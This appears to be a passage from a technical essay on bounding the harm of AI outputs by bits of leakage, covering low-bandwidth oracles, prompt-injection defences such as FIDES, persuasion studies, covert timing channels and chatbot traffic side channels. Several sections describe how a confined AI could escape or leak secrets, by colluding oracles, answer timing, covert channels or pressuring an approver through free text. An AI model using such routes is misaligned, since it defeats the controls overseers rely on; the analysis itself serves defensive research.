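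If the expected harm without a reply is one in a million, a single token from a language model, which can carry up to 16.6 bits, allows it to rise to 10%. Two tokens can carry 33.2 bits, which pushes the bound above 100%, so the theorem gives no useful limit for ordinary replies. It could still limit the harm from a 500-token reply, but only if the expected harm without the reply was below 2^(−8,300). The chance of guessing a large file of random-looking numbers is that small, but a determined person using a library has a greater chance than that of working out a dangerous procedure.

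### Why low entropy does not help

The theorem counts every message the model could send, so it is unsafe to replace 16.6 bits per token with the roughly 1.5 to 3 bits that chatbot text compresses to. Those lower figures reflect entropy, which weights each message by how often the model sends it. Even with them, 20 bits would cover only about 7 to 13 tokens.

Suppose the chatbot with the six-digit code replies "OK" in 999 conversations out of 1,000 and prints the code in the other one. The entropy of its replies is about 0.03 bits. If a random draw that nobody controls decides when the code appears, this low entropy reflects a low risk. The largest entry in the "OK" column is 0.999, and the largest in each of the million code columns is 0.001. These add up to about 1,001, so the theorem limits expected harm to 0.1%, which matches how often the chatbot gives away the code.

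Now suppose the model decides when to print the code. It can wait for the one user in a thousand who is ready to use it. In that conversation, the largest entry in every code's column is 1, the capacity is about 20 bits, and the user is certain to succeed, even though the average entropy in the operator's logs is still 0.03 bits.

An operator also cannot fix this by multiplying the average by a safety factor. Issa and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of mutual information is always at least as large as min-capacity. Their example is a channel that sends one bit and sometimes flips it. If it flips the bit 49.9% of the time, the mutual information is at most 0.0000029 bits and the min-capacity is 0.0029 bits, a thousand times more. The ratio grows without limit as the flip rate approaches 50%. Low entropy protects an operator only if something enforces it. One way to enforce it is to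 block replies that a safe reference model would rarely produce, which leads to a similar bound.

In the Miracle theorem, V_g(X|Y) is itself an average over the messages the receiver might see, so one message can multiply the gain by more than 2^k. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) shows that the chance of a message multiplying the gain by over 2^k/δ is at most δ. This follows because a quantity that is never negative can exceed 100 times its average at most 1% of the time. With 10 bits and a starting point of one in a million, the chance that a message leaves expected harm above about 10% is at most 1%. The all-or-nothing program comes very close to this limit. Its average factor is 8,193, but one time in eight it prints the secret and multiplies the gain by 65,536.

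Saeidian and colleagues show that the simpler promise of low leakage "nine times out of ten", which ignores the exceptions, can fail once someone processes the output. Their example has four equally likely secrets. Nine times out of ten, the output raises no secret's probability by more than a ninth, and otherwise it identifies the secret completely. Someone then merges each revealing output with an ordinary one, as a careless summary might. Only two outputs remain, and each raises some secret's probability by a fifth, so the promise is now broken every time. The limit based on min-capacity still holds after any such processing.

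### The harm that a message adds

Even a leakage of 300 bits may be harmless, if it raises an attacker's chance of success from 2^(−1000) to 2^(−700). Alvim and colleagues therefore also study the difference, which they call additive leakage:

V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X)

When gain stands for harm, the additive leakage is the extra expected harm that the message causes. In the last section's password database example, the ratio gave 10 bits both for an attacker who wants all 1,000 passwords and for one who wants any one account. The additive leakage is less than 2^(−9990) for the first attacker and 0.999 for the second.

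Researchers disagree about whether to use the ratio or the difference. Issa and colleagues favour the ratio for secrets that are hard to guess, such as passwords. Alvim and colleagues point out that an attacker weighing the cost of an attack cares about the difference, but they concede that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7. They roughly suggest worrying when both measures are large. For public harm, the difference seems the better measure because it is the damage that would not otherwise have happened. The Miracle theorem limits this difference to at most (2^k − 1) times the harm without the message.

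Additive leakage also works with negative values. Adding the same amount to every gain raises both terms equally and leaves their difference unchanged, so an operator may subtract benefits from harms. Multiplying every gain by a constant does change the result, so Alvim and colleagues require that, for each action, the gains from its best and worst outcomes differ by at most 1.

With that rule in place, the largest possible additive leakage of a channel is easy to compute if the prior is known and the receiver's goal is not. It is the average amount of probability that a message moves from some secrets to others. For the employer who starts at 80%, 10% and 10%, a reassuring tone moves about 0.15, a neutral one 0.16 and an urgent one 0.3. The average, weighted by how often each tone occurs, is 0.176. The tone cannot raise the employer's expected gain by more than 0.176, whatever the employer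 wants.

Finding the worst prior is much harder. Alvim and colleagues prove that deciding whether the additive leakage can reach a given threshold is NP-complete, even for an attacker who simply guesses the secret. This means that no known method stays fast as the table grows.

An operator who knows neither the prior nor the goal learns little from additive leakage. A channel that perfectly reveals one of n values has an additive capacity of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for one bit and 0.999 for 10 bits. Issa and colleagues give a general limit for a leak of k bits, which can raise an attacker's chance of guessing anything related to the secret by at most 1 − 2^(−k). Only very small leaks are reassuring by this standard. A leak of a hundredth of a bit, for example, can add at most 0.7 percentage points. For larger leaks, the operator still has to estimate how much harm the receiver could do without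 the message.

### Secrets that are only correlated with the input

A message can reveal information that no one entered into the system. In the standard example, from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, you know that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. You can then work out his height from a database of Lithuanian women's heights, although he is not in it.

Security researchers call this the Dalenius scenario. Dwork had attributed to the statistician Tore Dalenius the goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. The example shows that no useful database can meet this goal. Smith (2014), in *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum*, thinks the attribution is unfair. Dalenius wrote in 1977 that a reasonable starting point was to discard the idea of eliminating disclosure,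 and he proposed measuring the amount of disclosure alongside the benefit of the statistics.

Language models leak information in this way when they write. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but the larger models' themes gave it away often enough for a second model to pick up on it. One model trying to hide the word "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. In another example from the paper, a report on an unrelated subject contains phrases such as "running out of money", which might let a reader infer something about the finances of the company that deployed the model.

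The limit on bits covers these cases too. Let U be the thing the receiver really cares about, and suppose the message depends on U only through the input X. The probability of message y for a given value of U is then an average of the entries in column y of the original table:

p(y|u) = Σ_x p(x|u) p(y|x) ≤ m(y)

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the column maxima in the table for U are no larger than those in the table for X, and the Miracle theorem applies to U with the same k. Alvim and colleagues proved this bound for both the ratio and the difference. The bound holds even for correlations nobody has discovered yet. Their example is a person's favourite dish, which may be a harmless detail until medical research links it to a disease.

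In *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, Mestel showed that the bound for the ratio is also exact. If the prior rules nothing out, there are always correlated secrets for which the leakage comes arbitrarily close to min-capacity. For example, the tone did not help the employer guess the patient's condition with the 80-10-10 prior. But suppose the clinic has 100 patients, and the employer knows which 80 are healthy, which 10 are mildly ill and which 10 are seriously ill, but not which patient received the message. A blind guess at the recipient succeeds 1% of the time. An employer who hears the tone and names a patient from the matching group succeeds 1.9% of the time, an increase by the full factor of 1.9 that the table allows.

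*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) argues that only guarantees of this type, which compare what an attacker knows before and after the message, can rule out breaches through association. But the guarantee covers only the factor. An operator who has never thought of a particular U has no estimate of the harm the factor multiplies, which is the harm U could cause without the message.

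### Many messages

Bits add up over repeated use, so the factors by which they can increase harm multiply. Saeidian and colleagues show that the total leakage from a series of messages is at most the sum of what each can leak given the earlier ones, even when each step depends on the answers so far. An AI that answers one yes-or-no question a day can multiply harm by 1,024 in ten days. After 20 days the factor is about a million, so a limit that started from a one-in-a-million chance of harm no longer rules anything out.

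The sum can greatly overstate the leak. A password checker has a capacity of one bit per attempt, but 1,000 attempts do not yield 1,000 bits. Mestel proved that to find the maximum leak from a system without randomness, it is enough to count the different sequences of outputs the receiver could see under each strategy and take the logarithm of the highest count. Someone who tries 1,000 passwords can see 1,001 different sequences: success on the first try, on the second, and so on, or no success at all. The maximum is therefore about 10 bits. With the program that tests whether a secret number is smaller than the guess, each answer can double the number of possible sequences, so 20 answers do yield 20 bits.

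Mestel's main result concerns systems without randomness that have a finite number of internal states and pass information between two users. Over n steps, the capacity of such a system grows either in proportion to n or no faster than the logarithm of n, and a reasonably fast algorithm can determine which. A relay that forwards one of two symbols at each step is of the first kind and carries 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps.

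A scheduler for a shared resource is an example of the second kind. One user can take over the resource once and later release it, while the other user watches. Her only choices are when to start and when to stop. Over 1,000 steps, that gives her about half a million options, or 19 bits.

A language model that can choose between just two words at every step behaves like the relay. To get the slower growth, an operator would have to restrict the AI to a fixed number of events, such as a single alarm. An AI that may sound one alarm at any second of the day, or stay silent, still has 86,401 options, or 16.4 bits. The theorem about the two patterns does not cover systems that make random choices, as language models normally do when they pick tokens. Mestel leaves those systems, and systems with more than two users, as open problems.

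Mestel interprets growth in proportion to n as dangerous and logarithmic growth as safe, but warns that these labels will not suit every situation. They suit encryption keys, because after a million steps the scheduler has leaked about 39 bits, and an attacker who needs a 128-bit key still has a chance of only about 2^(−89). But if the harm starts with a probability of one in a million, the same scheduler uses up the 20 bits in about 1,400 steps.

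## What an AI limited to a few bits can still do

With free text, the 2^k bound from the last section stops being useful after a token or two. It stays useful for longer if the AI can only choose from a short list of prewritten answers. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, so one answer can multiply expected harm by at most n. If expected harm starts at one in a million and the list has ten answers, one answer can raise it to at most one in 100,000.

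### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this kind of restriction for AI systems that might be far more intelligent than people. They define an oracle as an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assume that its overriding goal is to escape its confinement, and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead someone to release it. An oracle that could write anything would therefore choose such an output.

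A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the only answers are "yes" and "no". For broader questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow any message shorter than that. This length depends on how a few words could affect a human reader, so the designers have to estimate it using their judgement rather than a theorem.

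The oracle earns a reward for each answer. Suppose the list contains n companies and the question is which share price will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, the oracle receives

R = (n − r) / (n − 1)

where r is the rank of the company it chose. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that the oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer. An oracle that planned ahead could give a series of answers that are harmless one by one and dangerous together.

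Separate oracles could also each supply part of a dangerous message. In one example, the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. The scheme works if they can check the first half and shut down the first oracle before starting the second. If they can only check the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, because both would gain from an escape.

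A short answer can also cause the outcome it predicts. If investors rush to buy whichever share the oracle names, the oracle may be able to make almost any company on the list the winner. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that in such cases the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". They recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same once people have heard it.

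They simulated a similar effect with imaginary companies. Each company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast and the oracle forecasts 6, the company earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. For this case they proposed a different design, the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by influencing readers, so its answers can be any length.

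### How quickly short answers add up

The table shows how many answers an AI would need to reveal the six-digit code from the last section, and the most information it could convey in 10,000 answers. Silence or a refusal counts as an answer if the AI can choose it.

| What the AI may output | Bits per answer | Answers needed for a six-digit code | Most bits in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 20 | 10,000 |
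| Yes, no or no reply | 1.58 | 13 | 15,850 |
| One of 10 options | 3.32 | 6 | 33,200 |
| One of 1,000 options | 9.97 | 2 | 99,700 |
| Any token | 16.6 | 2 | 166,000 |

Ten thousand bits (1.25 kilobytes) can hold several pages of prose. Chatbot text compresses to roughly 1.5 to 3 bits per token, so an AI could send a reader 3,300 to 6,700 tokens through 10,000 yes-or-no answers if the two shared a suitable code.

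### Agents that fill in a form

Developers of AI agents have adopted similar restrictions because of a more immediate threat, prompt injection. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email or a calendar. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by whether it is trusted and whether it is confidential. The planner, the model that decides which tools to use, normally does not see untrusted text. To learn something about that text, it sends a question to a second model that has no tools. The planner specifies the form of the reply, such as yes or no, one item from a list, or free text. FIDES ranks these forms by how much information they can carry. A security policy can then block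 free text from affecting an important action but allow a yes-or-no reply, on the grounds that the untrusted text has had at most one bit of influence.

Suppose a user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if one of three emails requests it. The second model reads the emails and answers "yes" or "no". If it answers "yes", the planner has it extract the date, time and participants, and FIDES passes these to the calendar without showing them to the planner. The attacker has one bit of influence over whether the planner creates an event, but can have much more influence over what the event contains.

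Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent without security policies and none against FIDES with its policies on. They left the restricted replies out of this test because most of the tasks did not need them, so the result supports the labels but provides little evidence about one-bit answers. Their guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still infer something about the data it has read.

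*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) calculates a limit in bits for a related restriction. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job, along with a list of the capabilities it may use, such as reading files or accessing the network. A checker between the model and its tools classifies every request as one of the listed capabilities or refuses it. A list of d capabilities gives d + 1 possible outcomes, so each outcome carries at most log₂(d + 1) bits, or 3.46 bits for ten capabilities. With ten capabilities, eight requests in a row have about 214 million possible sequences of outcomes, few enough for a program to check them all.

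Metere presents this figure as a limit on what a manipulated model can leak with each request, but it covers only the choice of capability, not the request's contents. An agent with network access can put a stolen file into a permitted request, and the checker will still record one choice out of eleven. The limit would apply to the whole request only if the contents also came from a short list. Metere's guarantee also excludes the ordinary messages the model writes to its user.

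### Ten yes-or-no answers from a stronger model

A few bits can contain valuable information. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues tested how much a weak model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could gain by asking a strong one, Claude Opus 4.5, ten yes-or-no questions.

Haiku tries to solve a problem, then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, such as whether a particular step is correct. Opus answers them and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers have to leave the computer that runs Opus. Haiku's questions can be sent to that computer, or the operator of Opus can reproduce them by running an identical copy of Haiku. An ordinary Opus reply to one of the competition mathematics problems averaged 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits if each token carries the most information the vocabulary allows. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a data centre could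 let its most capable model send out only such answers, and have a weaker model write the text that users see.

Recovery is the share of Haiku's initial failures that it solved after the exchange. On problems that Opus could solve, recovery ranged from 23% to 72% on five easier benchmarks and from 7% to 38% on three harder ones.

Those figures include whatever Haiku gained from checking its own work. To measure that gain separately, the researchers ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions and received no information from Opus.

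| Benchmark | Problems | Recovery when Haiku answers | Recovery when Opus answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | +4.2 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | −1.1 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | +9.2 |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | +5.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | −3.9 |
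| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | +1.5 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | +1.4 |

Of the 557 problems, Haiku corrected about 107 by itself and about 118 with Opus's answers. The ten bits from Opus therefore raised recovery from about 19% to about 21%.

Even this may be too generous, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether Opus could see the correct answers in these runs. In another version, Opus had to rely on its own solution, and a judge could end the exchange early if Haiku's answer looked good enough. This version also counted problems Opus could not solve either, and average recovery was 22.0% with Opus and 21.9% in the control.

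Asking 100 questions instead of ten did not reliably help. Recovery with Opus rose from 23% to 28% in school mathematics but fell from 72% to 56% in number theory, which had only 12 problems.

The transcripts help explain these results. Opus answered "yes" to every question in 31% of the successful recoveries. In one, Haiku asked whether it had applied a sales tax only to the nonfood items, Opus confirmed that it had, and Haiku changed its final answer anyway. In another 37%, one or two answers pointed to a specific mistake, such as a misreading of "10 times more". Many failures came from poor questions. For example, Haiku checked every step of an algebra solution without asking whether the set-up was right, and when a program had a bug, it asked whether to add optional notes about data types.

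Haiku could have learned far more from the same ten bits by asking better questions. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. If Haiku had asked for the answer's binary digits one at a time, Opus could have passed on every answer it knew, instead of helping with 7% of the problems.

A small model such as Haiku that cannot work out the first five decimal places of √17 could still find them with 17 yes-or-no questions, because there are 100,000 possible sets of five digits and each question can halve the range. Rinberg and colleagues underestimate this possibility when they write that no series of yes-or-no questions would help such a model.

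In other runs, Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them. Recovery rose to 13% on the expert questions and 52% on the programs, but Opus's questions can contain hints, so Haiku may have received more than ten bits. An operator who relies on a ten-bit limit should assume that the AI and the reader will use those bits well, especially if the AI is trying to get a message out.

### A signal to someone who is ready

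One bit can be enough to enable harm when the receiver already has everything else needed. Suppose a saboteur has the tools and the plans, and knows that a site will be unguarded on one of two nights. Guessing the night gives a 50% chance of success. If an AI reveals the night, the chance rises to 100%. This doubling is the largest increase the theorem allows for one bit.

The change may be much larger for the people who run the site. A saboteur who will not accept a 50% risk of arrest does nothing without the signal, like the attacker in the last section who never tries, but succeeds with the signal.

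The receiver can also be a machine. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. If the agent based that decision on a yes-or-no reply about text an attacker had written, the attacker would need to control only that one bit to trigger the change. The damage a "yes" can do depends on what the operator has connected to it.

### Wrong choices from a safe list

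In these agent systems, the worry is that untrusted information will get into a decision, whereas a leak lets secret information get out. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, call this contamination and define it as the amount a user learns about an untrusted input by observing the trusted inputs and outputs:

C = I(U; T_out | T_in)

U is the untrusted input, and T_in and T_out are the trusted input and output. The formula is the same as one for leakage, with "untrusted" in place of "secret" and "trusted" in place of "public". In the simplest example given, a program takes one trusted bit and one untrusted bit, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A user who knows the trusted bit can work out the untrusted one from the output. If both bits are random, the contamination is 1 bit.

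As with leakage, the total contamination from repeated runs can be less than the sum of the contamination from each run. If one run reveals the last bit of an untrusted number and a second run reveals the last two, the total is two bits rather than three, because the last two bits include the last one.

The measure also doesn't account for what the user does with the output. A program that outputs the trusted bit and the untrusted bit side by side has one bit of contamination, the same as the program above. Its user can disregard the untrusted bit, whereas a user who sees only the output of the program above learns nothing about the trusted bit if the untrusted one is random. Clarkson and Schneider call this loss suppression and treat it as a separate kind of damage. Neither measure accounts for how much harm a wrong decision does.

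A short list of allowed outputs can directly limit the harm an AI does. Suppose an AI approves or holds each of 1,000 payments. Two of the payments are fraudulent, and five are urgent enough that holding them would cause the customers serious trouble. Even an AI that always deliberately makes the worst choice can cause harm in only those seven cases.

In general, the chance of harm is at most the sum, over all permitted answers, of the chance of harm if the AI always gave that answer. This assumes that people respond predictably to each answer. This limit refines the one in the last section for bad events that depend on both the message and the unknown.

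This result depends on the AI's task as well as the number of bits it sends. The same AI could also use one bit per case to sort 1,000 patients into "healthy" and "ill". If 100 of them had a serious disease, it could harm all 100 by calling them healthy. Each answer on a list may look harmless by itself, so the designers also have to ask what happens when the AI gives it in the wrong case.

### Persuasion

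The length of an AI's messages may affect how persuasive they are, even though leakage does not measure persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy questions in text conversations. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

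The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters moved it by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per message and delayed its replies by about 92 seconds, its effect fell by 4.2 points, which put it level with the coached debaters.

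Cutting the text by about four-fifths reduced the effect by only about 30%, and the slower replies may have caused some of that reduction. The restricted AI still wrote about 350 words per conversation, which could carry up to thousands of bits given the size of its vocabulary, so the experiment does not show how persuasive an AI that could only say yes or no would be.

The number of factual claims seems to have mattered more than the number of words. The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could barely tell which claims were false. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, although they would count as misinformation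 under Clarkson and colleagues' measure.

The AI also changed what people did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the charity conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

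A longer exposure can persuade less than a short one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the margin of error around that estimate just reached zero. A single conversation in which the AI argued openly moved opinions about ten times as much. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of message length, because one chatbot argued covertly and the other openly. The covert chatbot may also have said little about the subject.

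Armstrong and O'Rourke's list would take away most of an AI's opportunities to persuade, because an AI that can only answer "yes" or "no" cannot flatter or make a stream of claims. That protection comes from the wording of the answers rather than the one-bit limit, since an AI that can either send a persuasive 2,000-word essay or send nothing also has a capacity of only one bit.

The restriction also fails if the person who approves an agent's actions reads its free text, because the AI can use any amount of text to obtain a one-bit approval. Metere acknowledges that the guarantee for agent skills does not cover an operator who has been pressured or tricked into approving a request.

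## Covert channels: information that leaves by other routes than the text

An AI that may answer only "yes" or "no" can still choose when to answer. If the receiver can tell 1,000 different delays apart, one answer can carry almost 11 bits instead of one. Limiting an AI's text therefore does little to limit how much information it can leak unless the operator also limits everything else an outsider can observe.

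### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described this difficulty for a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner, and Lampson called the task of ensuring this the confinement problem. A leak is harder to notice than a program doing its job badly, because bad work shows up in the results and a leak usually leaves no evidence.

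A program can leak data by copying it into a file its owner can open, which is easy to foresee. Less obviously, it could encode data in the amount it charges, since the owner needs a copy of the bill. Restricting the form of the bill would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The program could also signal by switching between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, which changes the machine's speed in ways the owner could observe while working on it. Lampson used the name "covert channels" only for routes like this last one, which are "not intended for information transfer at all".

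Other activity on the machine adds noise to such signals, which slows the leak but doesn't stop it. Lampson pointed out that, with a suitable code, a program can send a message reliably as long as it has any effect on the machine, however small. The channel in the earlier example, which flips each bit 49.9% of the time, can still carry about one reliable bit in every 350,000 uses.

Lampson proposed letting the customer decide in advance what the program may do through each channel. The operating system then enforces the decision, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. This can take a lot of computing resources, and it works only for channels that somebody has thought of. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. He suggested a less resource-intensive alternative, which is to accept some leakage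 and limit each channel's capacity.

### Computing the capacity of a timing channel

The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (1985) used the term "covert channel" more broadly, for any channel through which a program can send information in violation of the security policy (section *A Guideline on Covert Channels*). In a storage channel, one program changes something stored on the machine and another reads it. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of the machine to change the response times that another observes.

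Suppose an AI always gives the same reply, but can give it after either one second or two. A sender who uses both delays equally often conveys one bit every 1.5 seconds on average, or 0.67 bits per second. Using the short delay more often does slightly better. For a timing channel without noise, Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the formula

C = max H(X) / E(T)

H(X) is the entropy of the sender's choice of delay, E(T) is the average delay, and the maximum is over how often the sender uses each delay. The sender does best here by using the short delay about 62% of the time. The entropy is then 0.96 bits and the average delay is 1.38 seconds, so the capacity is 0.69 bits per second.

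Counting messages gives the same answer. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, describes this method, which Jonathan Millen developed. Let N(t) be the number of different sequences of delays that last exactly t seconds. Every sequence starts with a delay of either one second or two, so

N(t) = N(t−1) + N(t−2)

The numbers of different sequences that last one second, two seconds and so on are Fibonacci numbers. For ten seconds, there are 89 sequences. Over long periods, the count grows by a factor of 1.618 each second, and log₂ 1.618 is 0.69.

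Gligor applies the method to a secure version of the Unix operating system. In one channel, the sender fills a shared table of files or leaves room in it, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file. This channel carries about 48 bits per second. Another channel works in a similar way with directories, but one of its steps takes about three seconds, so it carries only about half a bit per second. Both figures assume no other programs are running. Other programs can reduce the rate by up to about 75%, but a defender can't rely on them to be running.

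### Speed limits for leaks

The 1985 guideline calls a covert channel "high" if it can carry more than 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and it did not seem right to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. The guideline accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, since many are built deep into a system's design and would be costly to slow down. Where possible, the system should also be able to record the use of any channel that can exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect serious leaks.

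Moskowitz and Kang show that reducing a covert channel's capacity can hinder honest users. In their example, all the users of a database must approve each change to it, and a spy signals to an accomplice by approving or vetoing the accomplice's changes. The system can obscure the signal by making users veto at random. With 15 users and a 10% chance of a random veto from each, their formulas imply that the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But honest users then need about five attempts on average to make a change.

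The thresholds take no account of what the secret is. The table shows how long different secrets would take to leave at each rate.

| Secret | Size | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 20 bits | 3 minutes | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 43 minutes | 4 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Satellite image | 2.1 million bits | 8 months | 24 days | 6 hours |
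| Weights of a one-terabyte model | 8 trillion bits | 2.5 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and argues that they should depend on the threat. A system that holds 10,000 satellite images of crops might tolerate a channel of 10,000 bits per second, because a spy would need more than an hour to copy 0.2% of the images and auditors would probably notice. But a 64-bit key that stays in use for eight hours could leak through a channel of 0.1 bits per second in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for a system that uses such keys.

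Keeping records helps less than the guideline implies. Gligor notes that someone reading a log generally cannot tell what information leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. Often they cannot even tell a covert signal from ordinary use of the same functions.

### Short messages over channels with no capacity

A channel can deliver a damaging message even if its capacity is zero, because capacity is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel whose first bit takes one clock tick to send, the second two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which falls towards zero as the message gets longer. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. If a tick is one second, a six-digit code takes 12 days. Another of their channels also has zero capacity, but it sends 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only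 noise afterwards.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion alongside capacity. It specifies how much leakage to tolerate in terms of a message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and how accurately it arrives. For example, a bank might decide that nobody should be able to send 20 bits in a day with 90% accuracy. They did not recommend particular values, but they expected the criterion to be stricter for more sensitive secrets.

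The Miracle theorem avoids this problem because it does not rely on a long-run average. To apply it to a covert channel, an operator has to count the bits that could leave during the whole time the secret matters. At 0.1 bits per second, an upper limit on the chance of harm that starts at one in a million reaches 100% after about 200 seconds.

### What encrypted chatbot traffic reveals

Information can also escape when nobody is trying to send it, through what security researchers call a side channel. Encryption hides the content of a chatbot's replies from someone watching the network, but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Many chatbots send each token as soon as the model produces it, and encryption typically adds a constant number of bytes to each piece of data, so packet sizes reveal token lengths.

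In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much an eavesdropper can learn from packet sizes and timing alone. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one up to 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the packet data to recognise the money-laundering conversations, and tested them on phrasings held back from training. Their score reaches 100% if the classifier ranks every money-laundering conversation above all the others. The best classifier scored over 97% for 17 of the models, and 71% for the most resistant one.

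An average would hide the danger to individual users. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, learning whether a given conversation is about it conveys less than 0.002 bits on average. But an observer who correctly identifies one of these conversations becomes almost certain of something that had a 0.01% chance of being true, which is a flow of about 13 bits by Clarkson and colleagues' measure of belief.

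McDonald and Bar Or estimate that, even if only one conversation in 10,000 is a target, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations for 17 of the models with no false alarms. They advise reading this projection conservatively, and it is fragile. For several models, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to find half the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would produce that drop. The experiment was too small to show how often false alarms would occur among millions of conversations.

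The defences they tested on two versions of GPT-4o mini helped only a little:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random padding to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in batches worked much better for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the pair had collected their data. Some other providers declined to act or did not respond.

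Eavesdroppers can learn more than the topic. Some systems produce predictable tokens faster than surprising ones. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, showed that these delays can reveal the topic of a conversation and, in restricted settings, the exact message. *NetEcho* (2025) describes an attempt to recover whole conversations from streaming traffic. McDonald and Bar Or also cite work on reply length, which can reveal the language of a translation, and on stored results, which let a model answer faster if another user has recently asked something similar.

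Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected encrypted traffic from 60,000 chats. A classifier used packet sizes, directions and timing to identify which of ten models was answering, with 97.7% accuracy, and which of six kinds of request the user had made, with 76.7% accuracy. For teams of AI agents, it identified the type of task from ten possibilities with up to 90.7% accuracy. The conditions favoured the eavesdropper, because the researchers ran the models on their own server, used only 60 different prompts, and gave the classifier the full list of possible categories in advance.

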